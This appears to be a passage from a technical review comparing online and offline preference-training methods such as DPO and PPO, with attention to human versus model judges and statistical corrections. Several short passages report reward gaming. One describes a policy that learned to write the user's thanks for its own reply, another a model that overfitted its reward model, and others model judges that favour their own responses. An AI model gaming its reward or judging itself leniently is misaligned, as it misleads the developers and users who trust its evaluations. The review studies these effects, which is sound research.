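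This is good evidence for collecting new comparisons as a model improves. It is weaker evidence about online and offline training in general, because both policies trained with PPO and generated their own responses. They differed in the human comparisons used to train their reward models. Only a third of the mixture came from the online policies, and another third came from rejection sampling, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

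The crowdworkers also changed over time. Bai and colleagues warn that their workers probably got better during the project, which would have improved the later labels whichever model wrote the responses. They also mention a possible effect in the other direction, which is that experienced workers may have moved on to more esoteric conversations because the researchers discouraged repetition.

The controlled experiment covered only helpfulness. The online tranche contains no red-teaming comparisons, so there is no similar test of whether fresh labels make a model less harmful.

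### Online DPO against offline DPO

In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared online and offline versions of the same loss. They started from PaLM 2-XS, the extra-small version of a Google language model, after supervised fine-tuning. The offline policy trained with DPO on stored human preference pairs. The online policy used the same prompts but replaced the stored responses with its own:

1. The current policy wrote two responses to each prompt in a batch of 128.
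2. PaLM 2-L, a much larger version of the model, chose the better response. It saw each pair in both orders, and the program averaged the results.
3. The program updated the policy on these new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

The team picked the best checkpoint of each policy by reading its responses and using another model, Gemini Pro, to compare them with the starting model's. Offline DPO would have done worse without this selection, because its summaries fared much worse in Gemini Pro's comparisons after about 3,500 training steps. Three people then scored each response from 1 to 5 and picked the best one.

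| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

Guo and colleagues don't state how many items people rated, but the percentages suggest possible totals. The helpfulness figures almost exactly match 58 wins, 21 ties and 20 losses out of 99 items. The harmlessness figures fit 78 items and the summary figures fit 91. Multiples of these totals would fit too.

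If ties count as half a win, online DPO's win rate is 69% on helpfulness (95% interval 61% to 77%) and 78% on harmlessness (95% interval 72% to 85%). The samples are small, but both intervals are well above 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

Raters also preferred online training when DPO was replaced with IPO, which targets a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected responses, or SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. On summaries, they preferred online IPO to its offline version by 65% to 4%, and online SLiC by 71% to 2%. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 54 and 63 items. The three online policies had similar quality scores, between 3.84 and 3.95, while the offline ones ranged from 2.93 to 3.46, so the choice of loss seems to have mattered much less when training was online.

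### The effect of a larger annotator

The offline policies learned from human labels and the online policies learned from labels by PaLM 2-L, so the experiment changed the labeller as well as the source of the responses. PaLM 2-L agreed with the human label on only 69% of helpfulness pairs and 70% of harmlessness pairs, so the policies could have learned quite different behaviour from the two sets of labels.

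For harmlessness, the labellers also had different instructions. The stored labels record only which response was less harmful, and many of the "chosen" responses are useless or still harmful. Guo and colleagues told PaLM 2-L to choose the response that was both helpful and harmless, giving priority to harmlessness. Raters then scored the quality of the results. An offline policy that had learned to give safe but useless replies could lose this comparison even if it was as safe as the online policy.

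The team could also correct the online labels when it noticed a problem. In early experiments, the online policy learned to write the user's next message, thanking it for being so helpful. The team told PaLM 2-L to treat such responses as unhelpful. Making the same correction offline would have required relabelling the stored data.

A smaller experiment shows how much the annotator mattered. On summaries, the team replaced the PaLM 2-L annotator with PaLM 2-XS, which is the same size as the policy. Raters gave the resulting online DPO policy an average score of 3.41, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.38 for RLHF, which in this study means online reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the stored human labels.

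Online DPO's lead disappeared with the smaller annotator, PaLM 2-XS. If these scores are comparable with the earlier ones, online DPO's score fell by 0.54 points, slightly more than its original lead of 0.49. Fresh responses may still have helped, because PaLM 2-XS is probably less accurate than the people who labelled the stored pairs, and training on fresh responses could have made up for its mistakes.

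Researchers could separate the two effects by having PaLM 2-L relabel the stored pairs and training an offline policy on the result. Any remaining advantage for online DPO would then come from the fresh responses. They could also train online DPO on human labels, but this would take a great many labels. Guo and colleagues noticed a change in a policy's behaviour after about 2,000 steps, which used about 256,000 samples, while Anthropic's crowdworkers supplied 22,000 online comparisons in about five weeks. Fully online training therefore usually relies on a model's judgements, which makes it hard to compare fairly with offline training on human labels.

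Guo and colleagues also asked raters to choose the best of four summaries:

| Method | Source of the training signal | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | PaLM 2-L, judging the current policy's responses | 58% |
| Offline DPO | Stored human labels | 7% |
| RLHF | Reward model trained on stored human labels | 6% |
| RLAIF | Reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's labels | 3% |
| Tie | | 26% |

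Online DPO's share of the votes is too large for vote-splitting to explain. But RLHF and RLAIF are also online methods, and raters chose them no more often than offline DPO. Training on fresh responses was therefore not enough to make raters choose a model more often, even when its reward model was trained on labels from PaLM 2-L.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the reward models became less accurate as the policy changed, because they stayed fixed during training. To test this, they trained online DPO with RLAIF's reward model. This version beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with the original online DPO. Gemini Pro, rather than human raters, judged this test. Both the DPO loss and the direct feedback from PaLM 2-L seem to have contributed to online DPO's success.

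### Longer responses

Online DPO produced significantly longer responses than the other methods, and raters often prefer longer text. To check whether this explained the result, Guo and colleagues sorted each method's summaries into six groups by length and compared the average human scores. Online DPO scored higher than the other methods at similar lengths.

This is evidence that raters didn't simply choose the longest summary. However, summaries of similar length may come from different posts, some of which are easier to summarize than others. The check also covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether length affected ratings of helpfulness or harmlessness.

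Another experiment gives some indication for helpfulness. The team trained two more online policies after telling PaLM 2-L to favour short or very short responses:

| Policy | Approximate length of responses | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, helpful | 120 tokens | 4.08 |
| Online DPO, helpful and short | 90 tokens | 3.72 |
| Online DPO, helpful and very short | 40 tokens | 3.26 |
| Offline DPO | Not reported | 3.44 |
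| Starting model | Not reported as a figure | 3.19 |

Shortening online DPO's responses by a quarter removed more than half of its 0.64-point lead over offline DPO. The shortest version scored below offline DPO. Part of this drop may reflect worse answers, because a 40-token answer can leave out useful information. Without knowing how long offline DPO's responses were, readers can't tell which version of online DPO would make the fairest comparison.

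### Offline methods against PPO

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" introduced DPO in 2023 and compared it with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using the same 6-billion-parameter starting model for both. The raters were 24 volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates in technical subjects. They were asked which summary better covered the post's most important points, and chose DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements.

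The judgements covered only 150 pairs of summaries. Two volunteers judged most of the pairs, and they agreed 65% of the time. Allowing for the pairs judged twice, the 95% interval for DPO's win rate is about 51% to 65%, so its lead is probably real but could be very small.

PPO may also have been a weak baseline. Raters preferred it to the supervised model it started from in only 57% of 122 judgements, which is compatible with no improvement. However, the team had hardly tuned DPO either.

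The volunteers' choices depended heavily on temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, with 0 amounting to greedy decoding. The same PPO policy won only 17% of 199 judgements when its temperature was 1 and its opponent's was 0, a much larger difference than the one between DPO and PPO. For the main comparison, the team set the temperature to 0.25 for DPO and to 0, the best setting for PPO, for PPO.

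In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) found a stronger preference for an offline method on the same task. Their 770-million-parameter starting model wrote eight summaries of each post, and an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons ranked them before the policy's training began. The policy then learned to give the better summary in each pair a higher probability than the worse one by a set margin. They compared it with a 6-billion-parameter PPO model from another team, whose summaries were already available.

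Three crowdworkers judged each item, and SLiC-HF won by 66% to 34%. A second version replaced the ranking model, which compares two summaries directly, with a reward model that scores one at a time. This version led PPO by 56% to 44%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of items for these tests. If they used a standard test on one verdict per item, the two significance results together are consistent with about 40 to 270 items.

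The policies also started from different models. Before preference training, raters already preferred Zhao and colleagues' model to the other team's by 56% to 44%, again not a significant difference. The reward-model version had the same lead after training, so there is no sign that its training worked better than PPO. The ranking-model version increased the lead, but its summaries were longer, averaging 37 words to PPO's 33. Zhao and colleagues report that SLiC-HF and PPO did about equally well among summaries of similar length.

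Both of these versions learned from their own starting model's summaries, not from old responses by other models. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version directly on the stored pairs, an approach closer to ordinary offline DPO. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, and the team left it out of the human comparison with PPO. As in the RSO study, the human evidence favours an offline method that learned from relatively fresh responses.

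Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, controlled more of the differences. They gave three offline methods and PPO the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, the same reward model and prompts from the same 100,000 examples. The offline methods learned from stored responses in different ways:

- **Filtering** kept only responses with above-average rewards.
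- **Reward-weighted regression** kept all the responses but gave those with high rewards more influence.
- **Conditional alignment** put each response's reward in the prompt, so that the model learned what a response with that score looked like. At test time, the prompt asked for a score of 5, although most training scores were between −2.5 and 2.5.

The team ranked the responses to 160 prompts by hand. Conditional alignment and PPO ranked about equally, followed by filtering, the supervised model and reward-weighted regression. Two of the three offline methods, filtering and reward-weighted regression, therefore did worse than PPO, and reward-weighted regression did worse than the supervised model it started from. Conditional alignment took 65 hours of GPU time and PPO took 730, so if the two are equally good, there is a strong practical case for conditional alignment.

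The evidence that the two models are equally good is limited. If people preferred one of them 55% of the time, a study with 160 decisive votes would have only about a 24% chance of detecting that preference. Hu and colleagues don't say how many people did the ranking. They also note that PPO's responses always contained phrases such as "Here are some", which could have let anyone familiar with the models recognize its responses.

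Raters ranked answers on richness of content, clarity and friendliness, but not on truth. When asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the conditional model answered 200 million. The PPO model answered 70 billion a day, or about 49 million a minute, so at least one of the two answers is badly wrong.

RRHF and Chain of Hindsight also compared well with PPO. Raters saw almost no difference between RRHF and PPO, and Yuan and colleagues' reward model gave the two policies the same average score. Raters tended to prefer Chain of Hindsight to PPO.

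Filtering and reward-weighted regression were the only offline methods in these studies that raters ranked below PPO. PPO may have done poorly partly because it is hard to tune and the researchers, who were proposing simpler alternatives, had less reason to spend time improving it. Xu and colleagues later studied how to improve PPO's performance and found that it could beat DPO, though their comparisons did not use human raters.

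### Human evidence since 2024

Human-rated comparisons of online and offline training are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. Recent direct comparisons, such as the one in *CroCo*, tend to use automatic scores, partly because developers often use a model judge to decide which policies are worth showing to people.

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), a report on training a family of Chinese chat models, compared 32-billion-parameter models trained with DPO and PPO. GPT-4 scored their answers to 683 questions, giving PPO an average of 6.75 out of 10 and DPO 6.68. Because of this small lead, the developers chose PPO for the human study, which compared it with the supervised model.

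Two annotators judged the responses to each of 400 prompts. PPO won 30% of the comparisons and lost 15%, with 55% ties. Its lead was largest in creative writing, at 40% to 8%, and almost disappeared in mathematics, at 16% to 14%. These results show that PPO improved the model, but raters might have liked DPO as much or more.

Developers also combine offline and online training, which makes comparing the two less relevant to their work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter models behind its social chat characters. After supervised fine-tuning, Meta used offline DPO on a small dataset, mainly for urgent fixes to safety and style, and then online reinforcement learning to make the characters more engaging.

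Nie and colleagues tested changes by randomly assigning real users to different versions of the model for a week. They measured engagement breadth (the average share of periods in which a user was active) and engagement depth (the amount of activity among people who used the characters at all).

One test compared training prompts from conversations with the latest model to those from conversations with earlier versions. The newer prompts increased depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. Another test compared online DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which learns from the scores of all the responses sampled for a prompt. GRPO increased breadth by 1.52%.

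These tests suggest that fresh data remains useful with much larger models than PaLM 2-XS. They don't show that online training is better than offline training, because every policy trained online. The first test compared older and newer prompts, and the policy generated new responses to both. Engagement also differs from helpfulness, since people may keep talking to a character that entertains them without helping them.

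Nie and colleagues' results also show why online training needs human evaluation. A reward model trained on user conversations rated one new version of the language model above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but when users tried the new version, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the new version had overfitted to the reward model, and began to treat reward-model win rates above 65% as a warning.

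The table below lists the main comparisons that people rated. The item counts for Guo and colleagues are the smallest that fit the published percentages.

| Study | Task | Raters | Items | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Helpfulness in live chat | Crowdworkers | Not given with the result | Policy with fresher human data clearly preferred | Both policies used PPO, and the workers changed over time |
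| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Helpfulness | 3 per item | 99 | Online DPO 59%, tie 21%, offline DPO 20% | A much larger model labelled the online data |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Harmlessness | 3 per item | 78 | Online DPO 60%, tie 36%, offline DPO 4% | The online labeller was also told to consider helpfulness |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Summaries | 3 per item | 91 | Online DPO 64%, tie 29%, offline DPO 8% | A much larger model labelled the online data |
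| Guo and colleagues, 2024, small annotator | Summaries | Human raters | Not given | Online DPO 3.41, offline DPO 3.46 out of 5 | A small model labelled the online data and people labelled the offline data |
| The team that introduced DPO, 2023 | Summaries | 24 volunteers | 150 | Offline DPO 58%, PPO 42% | PPO had not clearly improved on its starting model |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2023 | Summaries | 3 per item | Not given | SLiC-HF 66%, PPO 34% | Different starting models and longer SLiC-HF summaries |
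| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | General requests | Not given | 160 | Conditional alignment and PPO about level | The ranking ignored truth, and PPO's style was recognizable |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | HH-RLHF conversations | Human annotators | 100 | RRHF 27%, tie 48%, PPO 25% | Too few decisive votes to detect a modest difference |

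## Does the ranking hold when a model replaces the human rater?

Most comparisons of offline and online training now use a model to judge the responses. Model judges often reach the same overall result as people, but changing the judge can change the ranking of the methods. The ranking can also change when the judge stays the same, because the results depend on how well each team trained its models with each method. For example, two teams compared DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF with the same judge and got opposite results.

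### Reward models and model judges

Either a reward model or a model judge can replace a human rater. A reward model scores each response separately. A model judge is a language model that reads the prompt and both responses and follows written instructions about which to prefer. Researchers can change a judge's criteria by rewriting those instructions, while a reward model's criteria come from its training data. Both substitutes are cheap. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) collected about 60,000 verdicts from current models for about $157.

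The order of the responses can affect a model judge's verdict, but not a reward model's scores. Han and Kim had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, showing each pair in both orders. The models gave the same verdict in both orders for 79% to 89% of the pairs. Researchers usually count inconsistent verdicts as ties.

Response length can bias both reward models and language-model judges. If longer responses won more often in a reward model's training pairs, the model may learn to reward length itself. This bias may have helped DPO in Baheti and colleagues' study. A judge can also rate a response as more thorough just because it is longer, though its instructions can tell it not to.

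Model judges may also favour responses from models like themselves. Arena (2026), the company that runs LMArena, reports that judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favoured systems from their own developer more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Anthropic's systems less than the voters did, while GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured them more. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* argues that poor judgement may explain part of this apparent self-preference. A judge that can't answer a question may pick its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the right one, whoever wrote it.

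These faults can change a ranking. Han and Kim compared nine systems, which form 36 pairs. The two best judges, one of them Haiku, each put two pairs in the opposite order from human voters. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are larger than Haiku, each reversed six, so larger models were not closer to the voters. GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, and running with its reasoning turned off may have contributed. A majority vote of all five judges did worse than the best single judge.

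Collecting up to 100 verdicts per pair didn't solve the problem. For three of the judges, the verdicts still didn't settle on the voters' choice in 26% to 70% of the 23 pairs for which voters had a clear preference.

### DPO beats PPO, then PPO beats DPO

Baheti and colleagues in 2023 and Xu and colleagues in 2024 both trained 7-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF and named the same OpenAssistant reward model as their evaluator. This table multiplies Xu and colleagues' scores by 100 to match the other study's scale:

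| | Baheti and colleagues, 2023 | Xu and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA-7B | Llama 2 7B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| PRO | 54.1 | 52.9 |
| DPO | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| PPO | 48.0 | 71.8 |

The PPO scores differ by almost 24 points between the studies, while the scores for the other three methods differ by at most 2.5. The reversal therefore came from the PPO models, not from a change in DPO or in the evaluator.

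Xu and colleagues identify three techniques that improve PPO. The first is advantage normalization, which rescales the advantages in each batch to keep their size consistent. The second is a larger batch, with 512 responses by default instead of 64. The third is updating the reference model gradually during training instead of keeping it frozen.

These techniques explain little of the reversal. On HH-RLHF, PPO scored 70.6 without any of them, 71.6 with advantage normalization, 71.6 with large batches added, and 71.8 with all three. They mattered much more for programming, where a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems, with five attempts at each, rose from 18% to 44%.

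A more direct explanation is that Baheti and colleagues' PPO model wrote short answers, averaging only 17 tokens. Xu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 256 tokens, although a higher limit doesn't by itself make a model write more.

It is less clear why the first PPO model settled on short answers. The teams used different starting models, reward models for training, and settings, and PPO can be sensitive to such choices. When Xu and colleagues doubled the drift penalty, PPO's score fell from 71.8 to 62.9, while DPO's fell only from 61.1 to 59.7. When they trained on only the base tranche of the helpfulness data, PPO scored 60.2 and DPO 54.4. Testing the differences between the two studies one at a time could identify the cause.

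Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare PPO's and DPO's responses to 100 prompts. It chose PPO's response for 42 and DPO's for 30. The other 28 counted as ties because GPT-4's choice changed when the responses swapped places. It had no option to declare a tie. If GPT-4 were equally likely to choose either response, a split at least as uneven as 42 to 30 would occur about 20% of the time. The researchers asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, so the result doesn't cover harmlessness.

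The paper's main comparisons used no human raters, but an appendix reports a small human study with four people judging each pair:

| Comparison | Judge | PPO better | Tie | Other method better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| PPO against iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

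If people also judged 100 pairs, their preference for PPO over DPO is suggestive, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 8% of the time. They showed no clear preference between PPO and iterative DPO. A well-trained PPO model may therefore be better than one trained with offline DPO, but this study is too small to confirm it.

GPT-4 and the human raters produced similar totals even though they agreed on only 60% of the PPO–DPO comparisons (a kappa of about 0.39). Disagreements in one direction largely cancelled those in the other, but they won't necessarily cancel if a judge's errors favour one method.

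The same study produced a second apparent reversal. GPT-4 preferred HH-RLHF's stored responses to RRHF's by 39 to 28, whereas people in Yuan and colleagues' study had preferred RRHF's by 59 to 11. The two studies differed in both the judge and the trained model, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 and people disagree.

### Do related reward models favour each other?

Baheti and colleagues used two OpenAssistant reward models, a smaller one for training and a larger one for evaluation. If the two shared biases or errors, the evaluation could inflate the scores of A-LoL and PPO, which trained on the smaller model's scores, but not those of DPO, which learned directly from the preference pairs.

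Since DPO still came first and PPO last among the trained methods, any favouritism was too weak to determine their order. But it could have reduced DPO's lead over A-LoL, which was less than one point for the best variant.

Xu and colleagues kept the OpenAssistant model out of training. However, reward models from different teams can still share mistakes, and the scores for iterative DPO may show this effect. It trains on pairs that a reward model labelled, and it scored 67.8, well above ordinary DPO's 61.1. GPT-4 saw almost no difference between the two when it compared them with the stored responses:

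| Method | OpenAssistant score | Wins against stored response | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.1 | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| Iterative DPO | 67.8 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| PPO | 71.8 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

The evaluator may have rewarded features that also raised scores from the training reward model but not from GPT-4. Alternatively, the GPT-4 evaluation could easily have missed a real improvement because it used about 100 prompts. Several unrelated evaluators, or people, would have to score the same responses to show which explanation is right.

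### Tang and colleagues' simulated rater

Tang and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly in 2024 by using a model to define which responses were better. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on a dataset's human labels, then had it relabel the stored pairs.
2. The offline policy trained directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. For online training, a 770-million-parameter preference model learned from those same pairs. It then chose between new responses from the policy, which was the same size.
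4. The golden model compared each policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

Both policies were trained with the IPO loss, so the experiment doesn't compare PPO with DPO. Because the golden model supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, the results show how well each policy learned that model's preferences. People might have chosen differently, particularly where the golden model fit the original labels poorly.

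Tang and colleagues compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy's quality depends on how far it has moved from that model. The online policy had a higher win rate at most levels of divergence and a higher peak on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Tuning is unlikely to explain the online policy's advantage, because the team tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training.

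They then tested five possible explanations:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training covers a wider range of responses | Train offline on all the data from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Slightly better than the starting model, but still a low win rate |
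| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | Separate preference models were more accurate, but a policy's accuracy hardly predicted its win rate |
| The loss causes problems by pushing down rejected responses | Train only on the winner of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

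In the first test, training on the saved data in its original order is the same as repeating the online run. Putting the same data in random order removed most of the benefit, so the benefit came mainly from getting feedback on responses that the policy was likely to write at that moment. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the responses can be slightly out of date.

This explanation doesn't fit policies trained only on the winning responses, for which the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. With that simpler loss, the range of responses may therefore matter more and their order less.

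Tang and colleagues also varied the offline pairs. Widening the quality gap between the two responses didn't help by itself. Offline training worked better if at least one response came from the starting model, which fits the RSO study, where raters preferred policies trained on such responses. Guo and colleagues' raters also preferred policies trained online, so the golden model's overall ranking has some human support.

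### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later model-scored studies suggest that partly online training can provide most of the benefit of fully online training. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues found that semi-online DPO, which refreshes its responses only occasionally, performed about as well as online DPO, and that both did much better than offline DPO. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling is harmless.

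*Humanline* (2025) goes further and reports that modified offline methods can match their online counterparts. It draws on prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, to argue that online sampling and PPO-style clipping happen to imitate people's distorted sense of what a model is likely to write. The modified methods apply the same distortion selectively to stored data during training. If the results hold more widely, developers could get the benefits of online training without generating responses throughout the run.

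Two 2026 studies suggest that fresh responses may help only when the feedback on them is good enough. In one experiment in *CroCo*, online DPO performed worse than offline DPO. In their September study, Zhang and colleagues credited part of iterative DPO's advantage to its preference model and proposed a way to pass that model's information to an offline policy.

All four studies relied mainly on automatic scoring, so they have the same weakness as the earlier comparisons. A method that exploits a flaw in a reward model can score higher with a similar evaluator, and ruling that out would require a human study.

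### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO under one judge

A single win rate can hide differences between methods. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate several qualities separately. They trained LLaMA-7B on general instructions and safety data with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. ORPO is an offline method that combines supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on rejected responses and needs no reference model.

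The judge was Llama 3.1 70B, which compared each response with a reference answer. The table shows results on prompts from outside the training datasets, with responses sampled at a low temperature. The first two columns use 805 general prompts and the other two use 700 harmful ones. The factuality and conciseness figures are the share of responses that the judge rated at least as good as the reference. Proactivity measures whether a refusal also offers guidance or a safe alternative, and the safety score combines several measures.

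| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.0 | 53.4 | 9.8 | 60.3 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 58.4 | 42.8 | 85.7 |
| DPO | 63.4 | 31.7 | 55.8 | 90.5 |
| KTO | 65.8 | 37.8 | 29.8 | 78.5 |
| ORPO | 64.2 | 53.0 | 22.0 | 73.1 |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are the most factual, that PPO and DPO are the safest, and that PPO best balances conciseness with proactivity. ORPO was the least safe of the four. On a second set of 1,000 harmful prompts, PPO scored 99.5 for safety and DPO 98.2, so neither was consistently safer. PPO is the only online method in this group, and the results don't show a general advantage for online or offline training.

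PPO's ranking on factuality and conciseness is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives conflicting figures. Another table gives error rates that correspond to 65.7 for factuality and 17.1 for conciseness on the same test. With those figures, PPO would be about as factual as KTO and by far the least concise method. The conclusion about balance depends on which figures are correct.

The team also compared the judge with three expert annotators, who made 1,920 judgements on responses to 160 prompts. The judge and the annotators agreed on 98.4% of judgements about safety, 84.8% about proactivity, 77.6% about factuality and 63.2% about conciseness. The reported overall agreement of 81% is the simple average of these four figures.

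The agreement between the judge and the annotators supports the ranking less than it seems to, because the annotators rated responses from four other models, not from the policies in the table. Most of the four were much larger, and one was the judge itself. If these four models almost always gave safe answers, the judge could agree with the annotators on safety nearly all the time even if it was poor at spotting unsafe answers. Agreement was lowest on conciseness, the quality on which PPO and DPO differ most in the table.

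### Where judges and people disagree

GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts 72.1% of the time in Baheti and colleagues' study and 60% of the time in Xu and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO. These percentages are hard to compare because the studies used different responses and treated ties differently. Agreement also depends on which quality is being judged. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that, on pairs where 21 judges disagreed about the winner, the judges still agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy.

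Judges also do worse on items that divide people. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, introduced UPHELD, a set of conversations by professional writers. Models wrote the next turn, and five people compared it with the writer's version. They rated its content, style and reasonableness, but not its harmlessness. This table shows how often a judge using a five-point scale matched the most common human rating:

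| Agreement among the five people | Average share who gave the most common rating | Judge's agreement with that rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two agreed | 47% | 34% |
| Three or four agreed | 69% | 38% |
| All five agreed | 100% | 63% |

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge can't match everyone when people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found a similar pattern in text classification. The study checked whether two people agreed on a text, then compared the model with a third person. Models and people disagreed mostly on texts that had also divided the first two people, which suggests that the texts or instructions were ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't explain why UPHELD's judge gave a different rating on 37% of the turns that all five people rated the same.

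How well a judge appears to match people also depends on the human benchmark. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label and measure how well the judge matches it. Combining ratings removes some individual noise, so a judge may agree with the combined label more often than two people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied ratings of software texts, warns that this comparison can make judges appear to match or surpass people. A fairer test compares the judge and an individual person separately with the same group of other raters.

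In fine-tuning studies, average agreement can overstate a model judge's reliability. The judge may easily agree with people when one response is good and the other is nonsense. But two well-trained policies produce many pairs of similar quality, which are harder to judge, and the policies' ranking depends on those pairs.

A reward model trained for a particular group of voters can do much better. Arena trained one on millions of its own votes and reported in July 2026 that the model predicted human preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5. For models released after its training data ended in April, its ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. When two models were more than 10 Arena points apart, the reward model chose the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time.

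This shows that a model can predict the preferences of a familiar population on familiar kinds of prompts. The high correlation comes partly from comparing models of very different quality. Arena notes that live votes can't reliably separate models within five points of each other either. The reward model would also be a poor choice for the final evaluation of a policy trained to maximize its score.

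### Correcting model votes with a small human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between a few human votes and many model votes. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) describes how to combine them with prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the human votes to estimate the model's bias. Suppose a judge votes on $N$ prompts and people vote on a random sample of $n$ prompts that the judge has also seen. Let $f$ be the judge's vote and $h$ the human vote, with 1 for method A and 0 for method B. The corrected win rate is

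$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-f_j).$$

The first term is the judge's win rate over all prompts. The second term is the average difference between people's votes and the judge's votes on the prompts where both voted.

In an invented example, a judge compares PPO with DPO on 5,000 prompts and prefers PPO on 62%. People vote on 200 other prompts drawn from the same set, which the judge also votes on:

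| | People prefer PPO | People prefer DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge prefers PPO** | 95 | 27 | 122 |
| **Judge prefers DPO** | 13 | 65 | 78 |
| **Total** | 108 | 92 | 200 |

The judge picks PPO on 61% of this sample and people pick it on 54%, so the judge overstates PPO's win rate by about seven points. Subtracting those seven points from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 55%.

The uncertainty comes from both sets of votes. When the two sets are separate, the standard error is

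$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h-f)}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{0.236}{5000}+\frac{0.195}{200}} \approx 0.032.$$

The corrected estimate has a 95% interval of about 49% to 61%. The judge's votes alone would have given about 61% to 63%, which is precise but wrong as an estimate of people's preferences. The 200 human votes alone would have given 47% to 61%, so the correction removes the judge's bias but is only slightly more precise than using the human votes alone.

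The gain depends on how closely the judge follows people. A common refinement gives the judge's votes less weight when they are less informative. This table keeps the same win rates and changes only the agreement between the judge and people:

| Agreement | Value of 200 human votes with the simple correction | Value with adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 123 votes | 207 votes |
| 72% | 175 votes | 244 votes |
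| 80% | 243 votes | 305 votes |
| 90% | 475 votes | 530 votes |

When the model judge agrees with human raters 60% or 72% of the time, the simple correction is less precise than using the human votes alone. Adjusting the weights avoids that loss, but a judge with 60% agreement still adds almost no precision. With 80% agreement, researchers could detect a 55% win rate with about 530 human votes instead of 785.

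The prompts people vote on have to be a random sample, because a correction based only on the easiest prompts won't fit the difficult ones. Researchers also need a separate correction for each pair of methods, because a judge's bias towards long answers may favour DPO over PPO but have little effect on a comparison between two versions of DPO.

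## How is response diversity measured, and can people rate it?

A win rate compares one response per prompt from each policy, whether the judge is a person or a model, so it doesn't show how much a policy's responses to the same prompt vary. Researchers measure this diversity separately, mostly with automatic scores and occasionally with human ratings.

### Different answers to one prompt, or to many

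A model's answers can vary within a prompt, when it responds to the same prompt several times, or across different prompts. If a model has one fixed, well-suited answer for each prompt, its answers vary widely across prompts but not within them. If it gives the same apology to every request, its answers don't vary in either way.

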